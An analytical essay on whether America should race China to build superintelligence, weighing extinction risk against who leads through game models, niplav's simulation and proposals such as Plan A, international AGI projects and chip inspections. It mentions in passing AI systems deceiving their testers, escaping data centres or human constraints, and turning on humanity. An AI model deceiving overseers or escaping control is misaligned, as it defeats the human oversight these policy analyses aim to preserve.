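These limits depend on how much each government values mutual restraint, which advocates of racing dispute. Katzke and Futerman assume that governments care most about their own survival. A ruler who would rather dominate the world than share it might still most prefer to race while the other side holds back, even if most citizens would prefer mutual restraint, and the prisoner's dilemma would return.

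Even a government that only wants to survive might build superintelligence despite the risk of losing control of it. Katzke and Futerman imagine that America is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control. If America holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it instead, which the American government considers just as bad as losing control. Going ahead therefore gives a 90 percent chance of a good outcome, compared with 80 percent for holding back.

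An impartial person might disagree with Washington here. Suppose China would also have a 10 percent chance of losing control, and that a world without superintelligence would be as good as one where America built it safely. Holding back is then worth 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × r, which is more than 0.9 whenever r is above about 0.56. The physicist Arthur Compton took a more extreme view of the chance that the first atomic bomb would set fire to the atmosphere. He thought it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to take any such risk with humanity.

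Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that a close contest makes restraint more attractive. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, while the other starts ten miles away, might as well run, but two runners who start side by side should call the race off if they can.

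This is a good argument for two governments that fear defeat, but it is weaker for an impartial person who puts r at 0.8, since losing then reduces the future's value by a fifth rather than eliminating it. Goldstein and Salib also assume that the prize grows with the size of the lead, so a small lead is worth little. If the winner instead takes the whole prize, extra effort helps most when the contest is close. In the game of Roussel and colleagues, racing against a rival that pauses adds 32 points to an evenly matched state's chance of winning, but raises a strong favourite's chance only from 95 to 99 percent. Two equal rivals would therefore gain the most from an agreement and also be the most tempted to break it.

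### Whether a leader would spend its lead on safety

Aschenbrenner responds to the danger of racing by arguing that a state far ahead of its rival can slow down when it matters without losing its lead. The model of Armstrong and colleagues supports this when everyone knows everyone's skill. Even with r at 0.1, a leader with a gap of 0.9 would take every precaution.

But racing to build a lead could create risks that the leader then has to undo. Suppose careful development carries a 10 percent extinction risk and racing raises it to 12 percent. If safety research cuts the risk by a fifth each year, the leader has to pause for about ten months to get back to 10 percent. If AI researchers worked twice as fast, about five months would be enough. Aschenbrenner's plan therefore works best if AI greatly speeds up safety research and the leader pauses to do it.

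Katzke and Futerman doubt that a state could get a comfortable lead without provoking an attack. They see three ways to avoid one:

- Its rivals haven't realised how important superintelligence is, in which case there is no need to race them.
- It keeps the project secret, which is unlikely when the data centres are so large.
- Its rivals think they might win, which means the race is too close to leave much time for safety.

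They may be too pessimistic, since a nuclear-armed rival could also decide it would lose more from war than from falling behind. But a lead long enough to make a state safe would also alarm its rival the most.

The AI companies that would have to slow down have a poor record of prioritizing safety. In 2023 more than 30,000 people signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and the leading companies carried on. OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the alignment of superintelligence, reportedly never provided it, and closed the team in 2024. In 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge not to train a new system unless it could guarantee that its safety measures were adequate. Competition plausibly explains all of this, but the companies mostly compete with each other, and some of it would probably have happened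 even if China had no AI industry.

The American government has not done much better. According to Rendall and colleagues, the Trump administration said it wanted "global AI dominance" and used the fear of losing ground to argue against regulation. In early 2025 its Department of Government Efficiency set out to dismiss all probationary federal employees, who included most of those working on AI. The administration also loosened export controls so that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China, which gives up part of the lead that Aschenbrenner wanted to use for safety.

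Amodei's call for slower development and the White House's accord on superintelligence are signs of movement away from racing. An adviser who recommends racing now and slowing down later should still say who will order the slowdown and why that person will be willing to do it.

Some safety measures would barely reduce America's lead over China. Astral Codex Ten estimated in 2025 that America had about ten times as much computing power as China, a lead of one to two years. The safety rules then under discussion mostly required companies to test their models for dangerous abilities and publish their safety policies. Such tests might cost OpenAI $25 million, compared with at least $25 billion to train GPT-6. People in the industry suggested that the total, including paperwork and delay, would be about 1 percent of the cost of training. Outside audits and chip tracking might add another 1 percent.

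The lead would then fall from 10 times to 9.8 times, a loss of three to six days by the same conversion. Selling advanced chips to China might cut the lead to about two times. Politicians who say that testing would lose the race but support those sales are worrying about the smaller threat to the lead.

The rules might even help America lead, since a data centre that an AI can't escape from is also harder for a spy to break into. But this estimate covers only testing and disclosure, not a serious slowdown. A six-month pause would use up half of a one-year lead, or a quarter of a two-year lead.

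### Whether the more careful state should be first

If one state would build AI more safely than the other, helping it win could reduce extinction risk. Suppose AI from the liberal state would carry a 5 percent risk of extinction and AI from its rival 20 percent. If each state is equally likely to be first, the overall risk is 12.5 percent. If racing raises the liberal state's chance of being first to 80 percent, the overall risk falls as long as haste doesn't raise the risk from its AI above about 10.6 percent, slightly more than double the original 5 percent.

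That result depends on the liberal state being much more careful than its rival. If the liberal state's risk is 10 percent and the rival's is 12 percent, racing makes the world safer only if it adds less than one percentage point to the liberal state's risk. Racing might also make the rival more reckless. In the first case, if haste raised the rival's risk from 20 to 30 percent, the liberal state would have to keep its own below about 8 percent for racing to make the world safer.

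It isn't obvious which state would be more careful. China's ruling party puts its own survival first, so it has a strong reason to fear an AI that won't obey it. The party already supervises AI companies closely. The Chinese government has declined to buy H200 chips that America was willing to sell, and it has publicised court rulings that protect workers from replacement by AI. A government that will slow its AI industry for jobs and self-sufficiency might also slow it to prevent an AI takeover.

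These decisions are weak evidence about safety, though, because refusing American chips also helps Chinese chipmakers and protecting jobs also prevents unrest. According to Astral Codex Ten in 2025, most Chinese officials didn't really believe in superintelligence. A government is unlikely to slow down for a danger it doesn't expect. Officials in authoritarian states also have reasons to hide bad news, as Soviet officials did at Chernobyl. An engineer in Beijing who noticed that a model was deceiving its testers couldn't go to a newspaper, as an engineer in San Francisco could, and would have to tell the party privately and hope that someone wanted to know.

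American companies publish more safety research, but it is unclear whether this makes their models safer in practice. The argument for helping the more careful state win is sound, but the evidence that these two states differ much in how careful they are is too thin to justify much extra haste by either.

Either state could make the other's AI safer without slowing down. During the Cold War, America told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that stop people from using nuclear weapons without authorisation. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing solutions to alignment in the same way, since no government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence.

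### If the rival races anyway

How much risk racing adds depends on how the rival would respond. Holding back may seem pointless if the rival will build dangerous AI regardless. A game by Roussel and colleagues gives a rough idea of the added risk for two evenly matched states. In the game, a winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.

| The rival | Risk if we pause | Risk if we race | Our chance of being first if we pause | If we race |
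|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races whatever we do | 12% | 15% | 18% | 50% |
| Pauses whatever we do | 0% | 12% | 50% | 82% |
| Copies us | 0% | 15% | 50% | 50% |

If the rival is certain to race, racing adds only about three percentage points to the risk of extinction and greatly improves our odds of leading in AI. If the rival copies whatever we do, racing adds 15 points and doesn't improve those odds.

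Restraint does more good when a state is well ahead. Suppose a state has a 95 percent chance of winning if both states race. If it pauses while its rival races, it still wins 81 percent of the time, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 15 percent to about 3 percent. In this game, pausing is the better choice even when r is 0.1. The state behind would keep racing, because it has no other way to win. So a leader sometimes has good reason to slow down alone, which is the strongest form of Aschenbrenner's idea about using a lead.

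Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They think such certainty is unrealistic, since racing can convince a rival that it has to race too. In 2025 they did not think a race between states had begun, because governments were spending little on the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and companies were giving away many powerful models. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues, who doubt that China is racing, still saw no secrecy around AI like that around nuclear weapons.

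The evidence therefore favours the bottom row of the table more than the top one, at least for now. That would change if China had a secret project, or if an American crash programme made Chinese leaders start one.

### What the risk estimates measure

Roussel and colleagues assume the 15 percent in that game, basing it on surveys of AI researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction is often around 5 percent. In a 2023 survey of about 2,800 researchers, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe such as permanent loss of control. Rendall and colleagues report from the same survey that 40 percent saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The superforecasters mentioned earlier put the risk of extinction this century at 1 percent.

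The 2023 survey is also out of date. Its respondents gave even odds that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047, which now looks much too late. If AI reaches that point sooner, there will be less time for safety research. But researchers have also learned a lot since the survey about how real systems behave, so it is hard to say whether their estimates of extinction risk should rise or fall.

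These figures are all for the total risk, but the choice between racing and restraint depends on the difference between the risk with a race and the risk without one. Suppose a researcher thinks a race is as likely as not and puts the overall chance of catastrophe at 10 percent. They could believe the risk is 10 percent with or without a race, or that it is 19 percent with a race and 1 percent without one. In the running example with r at 0.8, racing is worthwhile only if it adds less than about six percentage points of risk, so the first belief would support racing and the second would rule it out.

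## A worked calculation, and the option of a joint project

Hardly anyone who argues about racing gives figures for the extinction risk both with and without a race. The pseudonymous blogger niplav did so in *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing* (2024), and also put values on the futures that might follow. niplav expected the calculation to favour restraint and was surprised when it slightly favoured racing.

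The post is not reliable as a forecast today. It assumes that the United States, if it raced, would most likely build transformative AI around 2037, which now looks much too late, and niplav chose many of the numbers to suit a typical reader instead of giving personal estimates. But niplav shows every step, so readers who disagree with a number can change it and see how the result changes.

### What the simulation compares

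America has three options in the post. It can race to build advanced AI. It can drop out and share its safety research, leaving China to build advanced AI alone. Or it can try to persuade China and others to join a joint project, an international body that builds advanced AI for all its members. niplav sets the value of extinction at 0 and the average value of the joint project's future, if humanity survives, at 1.

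For each uncertain quantity, niplav chose a range of plausible values and had a computer draw many thousands of random values from it. These are the averages and the resulting expected values.

| Who builds advanced AI first | Extinction risk | Value if humanity survives | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, after a race | 10% | 0.95 | 0.855 |
| China, after a race | 20% | 0.80 | 0.640 |
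| China, without a race | 15% | 0.85 | 0.722 |
| Joint project | 2% | 1.00 | 0.980 |

America won about 53 percent of the simulated races, so racing scores 0.53 × 0.855 + 0.47 × 0.640 = 0.754, compared with 0.722 for dropping out. We can calculate both scores by hand, because the simulation draws risks and values independently and only their averages affect the expected value. The random draws do show how unsure niplav was. In about one in twenty of the simulated futures that China leads after a race, survival is worse than extinction.

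After a race, the value ratio r is 0.80 / 0.95, or about 0.84. niplav puts it this high for several reasons. Any government would probably settle space unwisely, and there might be a 35 percent chance that American officials would ignore the voters and take power for themselves. niplav also borrows another writer's question of whether we would notice, walking around Europe today, if Carthage had beaten Rome.

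One commenter thought the numbers gave a false sense of precision and that a simple ranking of the outcomes would do. But people can agree that the joint project is best, followed by an American victory, a Chinese victory and then extinction, and still disagree about racing, because that decision also depends on how likely each outcome is and how much better each is than the next.

### What drives the answer

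The average extinction risk in a race is 0.53 × 10 + 0.47 × 20 = 14.7 percent, and without a race it is 15 percent. So the model contains almost no trade-off between survival and a better winner. Racing is the better option in the model because it gives America about an even chance of leading instead of none, without raising extinction risk. The result therefore doesn't show that beating China is worth extra extinction risk.

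A few changes to the inputs give very different results:

| Change to the model | Racing | Dropping out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| America wins 90% of races | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| China's risk without a race is 10% | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| The risk is 60% with a race and 45% without one | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| China-led futures are worth a tenth as much | 0.48 | 0.07 |

The third row matters because the 15 percent is mostly a guess about how much haste affects safety, and dropping out would be better if China's risk without a race were below about 11 percent. niplav suspected that alignment is either easy or hard and that extra effort doesn't change the odds much, so removing the race lowers China's risk by only five points. A commenter replied that this assumes the conclusion, since the usual objection to races is that they reduce the effort put into alignment. Another commenter, who had found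 racing harmful using their own model, thought an unhurried China would probably be safer than a hurried America, but called this debatable.

The figures in the fourth row are niplav's own. In the comments, niplav put the chance of catastrophe at about 60 percent, mostly from scenarios with a race, and at about 45 percent without one. On those numbers niplav, who built the model, should reject the conclusion in its title, because even if America were certain to win, racing would score 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38 and be the worse choice.

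Another problem is that the model puts America about a year ahead, yet China wins almost half the races. The program draws each country's date separately from a very wide range, so it might draw 2033 for China and 2060 for America, as if advanced AI could be easy for one country to build and extremely hard for the other. One commenter suggested drawing a date for America and then adding a year, give or take another year, to get China's. America would then win about 84 percent of races, and racing would score 0.82. niplav later linked the two dates in some way and reported that the results barely changed, so China presumably still won often in the revised version.

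The model also assumes that China is certain to come first if America doesn't race. A commenter pointed out that China might slow down too, and niplav agreed that America could go more slowly and still have a good chance of winning. Suppose an American victory is as risky and as valuable under restraint as after a race. If America wins 53 percent of races, restraint is the better choice when it leaves America at least a 24 percent chance of coming first. If America wins 90 percent of races, restraint has to leave it at least an 84 percent chance. For someone confident in America's lead, the choice therefore depends on how much of that lead restraint would use up.

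### When a joint project is worth seeking

In the post, a country that seeks a joint project and fails ends up in the same position as one that drops out. If s is the chance of success, seeking the project scores

s × 0.98 + (1 − s) × 0.722

niplav tried only two values. At a 10 percent chance of success the score is 0.748, slightly worse than racing, and at 20 percent it is 0.774, which is better. The post therefore says that advocating a joint project is worthwhile if its chance of success is at least 20 percent. The actual threshold is where the score equals 0.754, at about 12 percent.

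That threshold rises quickly if America is likely to win a race. If America would win 90 percent of races, the joint project needs a 43 percent chance of success. The threshold is also higher, at about 45 percent, if America would win 53 percent of races but China-led futures are worth only a tenth as much as niplav assumes. In both cases a failed joint project does more harm, because it gives China the lead.

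But failed talks might just return America to the race. A commenter who favours an international project said that nobody has to stop competing while the other side refuses to sign. If so, seeking an agreement is worthwhile at any chance of success, as long as the talks have no downside. If they do have one, the chance of success they need is still low. For example, if the delay cut America's chance of winning a later race from 53 to 45 percent, the talks would need about a 7 percent chance of success. If it cut that chance from 90 to 80 percent, they would need about 13 percent.

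A signed agreement could also be worse than no agreement, because China might join and then build advanced AI in secret. Suppose successful cheating is as bad for the world as China building AI alone. On niplav's numbers, a sincere agreement gains 0.226 compared with racing and a broken one loses 0.032, so talks are worthwhile unless cheating is more than seven times as likely as sincere cooperation. If America has a 90 percent chance of winning the race, a sincere agreement gains 0.147 and a broken one loses 0.111, so talks are a mistake if cheating is more than about 1.3 times as likely as sincere cooperation. A country that expects to win easily therefore has more reason to insist on strict inspections.

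### How each side's choice affects the other

Several commenters thought that calculating from one side's point of view was the wrong approach. One said that if both governments believe slower AI would be better, they face a prisoner's dilemma in which they may be reasoning in the same way. Identical twins in separate rooms could expect to make the same choice, so each would in effect be choosing between both racing and both holding back. Another commenter replied that America and China are not much like twins. They have different fears and information, and neither can count on the other to reach the same conclusion.

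A more ordinary reason to cooperate is that governments make decisions repeatedly. In the prisoner's dilemma from earlier, each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 4. Suppose each state promises to hold back until the other races, and then to race forever. A state that races first gains one point in that round and loses one point in every later round. Holding back is worthwhile if each round has at least an even chance of being followed by another.

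Cooperation also requires that the states not know which round will be the last. If both know that it is round ten, neither has a reason to hold back in that round. Nothing they do in round nine can then affect round ten, so they have no reason to hold back in round nine either, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to round one. The commenters disagreed about whether real governments think this way. It seems doubtful that they do, but AI makes the problem more serious because a state that gains a decisive strategic advantage ends the game. A government a month away from superintelligence has little reason to fear being punished next year for cheating now. An agreement would be much easier to keep if it started early and let inspectors detect cheating long before it succeeded.

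One commenter wanted America to stop building advanced AI and threaten China with conventional force unless China stopped too. This would avoid giving China the lead, but would add a risk of war that niplav's model leaves out. Another commenter warned that China would have no reason to negotiate if it knew America would never compete in response.

### Proposals for slowing down together

In January 2026 Forethought published two proposals by William MacAskill that would leave America with most of the power. One is a global convention to draft treaties on AI safety, new weapons, space resources and the rights of digital minds. America would promise to pause the development of its most advanced AI for a month once a panel of experts decided that AI progress was about to accelerate dramatically. Any country that verifiably paused as well could send delegates to help with the drafting. MacAskill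 expects America to have the final say, much as it wrote most of the United Nations charter.

A month's pause alone would do very little for safety. If research cuts the risk by a fifth each year, a month's work reduces a 10 percent risk to 9.8 percent. Unless the delegates agreed to a longer pause or to strict rules, the convention wouldn't lower extinction risk substantially. The convention wouldn't change who leads as long as America was more than a month ahead, though it might make an American lead better for everyone else. Forethought discusses the objection that America could ignore the treaties once it had all the power. MacAskill replies that America might keep to them anyway, or accept ways of enforcing them during the negotiations. A commenter also worried that the panel might declare an explosion when none was happening, or that everyone might wait for one that never came.

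Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a joint project very different from niplav's. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. America would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as which values to give the AI, would need a two-thirds majority and the consent of at least six of the nine founders. Half the data centres would be in America, but every founder's leaders could shut them all down, which would make it hard for an American president to seize the project. Members would ban training the most advanced AI anywhere else.

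This project would improve the odds that liberal states lead and reduce the danger of a single country ruling the world. Its effect on extinction risk depends on China. MacAskill would encourage China to join, and leaves Taiwan out of the founding group partly for that reason, but he doubts that America would accept China as a founder. If China were left out, it might race harder or resort to force. The project would also pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as companies would otherwise carry out, speeding up AI in the hope of being able to stop at the right moment. So we can't assume that its extinction risk would be 2 percent, the figure niplav used for a project with no rivals. Rendall and colleagues compare international AI monopolies to the Baruch Plan for controlling atomic energy, and expect some of the same obstacles.

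### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, includes China from the start. Its "Plan A" shows how an agreement between the two countries could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan would also spread power across more companies and countries.

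Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains how two governments that expect each other to cheat could still make the deal work. Few companies design advanced AI chips and few factories make them, so inspectors could track every new chip. The governments would also trace existing chips through sales records and move them to data centres that both sides could monitor. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that this would account for 98.5 percent of chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The monitoring equipment might take one or two years to develop.

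The two countries would then raise a shared limit on AI capabilities, stopping in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. They would keep those systems in secure data centres and put vast numbers of them to work on alignment. China might accept because it shares America's fears and, being behind, would find an enforced tie attractive. America would give up its lead but gain protection against dictatorship at home. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) quote Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the plan, as saying that no president could use nuclear weapons to become dictator of the United States, but that superintelligence could help one do so.

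If the deal collapsed after five years, each side would have far more chips than before, and the race would resume at a faster pace. The plan therefore puts new data centres where the rival can destroy them without killing anyone or starting a world war. America might build in Mongolia, for example, and China in Canada. It is hard to imagine either government agreeing to this today.

Plan A would lower extinction risk and leave neither country in the lead. We can compare it with racing if we assume that a tie is worth as much as an even chance of either side winning. In the running example, racing gives the liberal state an 80 percent chance of leading. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even under Plan A. If we count all of that as extinction, Plan A is better than racing when the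 extinction risk from racing is above 20 percent at r = 0.8, or above 43 percent at r = 0.1. Kokotajlo thinks AI is more likely than not to turn on us under current conditions, so he should prefer Plan A in both cases. Someone who thinks racing carries a 15 percent risk should prefer racing in both cases.

Plan A puts the chance that something like it happens at 5 to 20 percent. That range includes the 12 percent threshold from niplav's model, but the comparison is misleading because the threshold assumes a joint project with a 2 percent risk. If the risk is 15 percent and the other numbers stay the same, the threshold is about 25 percent. The threshold also applies only if America would drop out of the race if talks failed, which Plan A doesn't ask it to do.

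Tracking chips might not be enough. On LessWrong, a commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement expected researchers to discover how to build superintelligence on modest hardware, and wanted the governments to restrict who could learn about new methods. Plan A instead makes AI research public, partly so that outsiders can check it for safety. Another commenter asked what would happen if only the two governments knew an extremely efficient method. Each could then run superintelligence in secret, and the deal would last only if both were frightened enough to refrain when nobody was watching. Restricting knowledge might therefore delay the problem, but it probably can't replace inspections forever. Kokotajlo was open to stricter limits if there was enough political support, though he worried that they would worsen public debate about the risks.

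*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would forbid superintelligence until people could develop it safely. The treaty would lower extinction risk, but it would also take away America's lead. The proposal lists this as a drawback, along with losses to industry and the chance that inspections would reveal secrets. The treaty would suit anyone who thinks the risk from racing is high or that r is close to 1.

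### Smaller steps

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Such tools wouldn't reduce extinction risk or change who leads unless governments used them. But an agreement is much safer to sign if each side can catch the other cheating, especially for a country that expects to win the race. The letter also shows that many of the people building these systems would like a way to slow down.

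Amodei's plan of November 2026 doesn't depend on China's agreement. The laws it outlines would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies, and let the government block dangerous training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The plan would probably lower extinction risk, though the waiting period alone wouldn't lower it much. By the same calculation as for the one-month pause, a 90-day wait would reduce a 10 percent risk to about 9.5 percent. Four such waits would reduce it to about 8 percent and use up a one-year lead if China kept going at full speed, which it might not be able to do. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing America slows China too. He therefore now thinks America should regulate its own companies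 first and then invite China to match it. If he is right, Amodei's plan would have little effect on who leads, which fits Anthropic's view that democracies must stay ahead. The power to block training might do more for safety than the waiting period, but only if the government is willing to use it.

### What the two governments have said

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Thorbecke (December 2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said that AI should always remain under human control. Voice of America (November 2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, reported that the US Treasury secretary said humans would always take part in military decisions made with AI. Neither government put that agreement in a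 written statement after the talks.

A rule about military decisions could prevent an accidental war, but would remove only a small part of the extinction risk. It wouldn't stop either country from building an AI it couldn't control, and it wouldn't affect who leads. The talks matter more as a possible first step towards something like Plan A, which would put Chinese inspectors in American data centres. That still looks far away. Later that month, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that America opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, November 2026).

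Concern in China appears to be growing. In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post from the same month, reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

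The essay is evidence about how China would respond to an offer, though it doesn't itself lower extinction risk or change who leads. China's response matters a great deal in every version of the calculation. The essay also weakens the earlier evidence that Chinese officials don't believe in superintelligence. But officials who come to believe in an intelligence explosion will also see what the winner might gain, and could decide to start a secret project instead of signing a treaty. An early American offer that China could verify would make the treaty more attractive.
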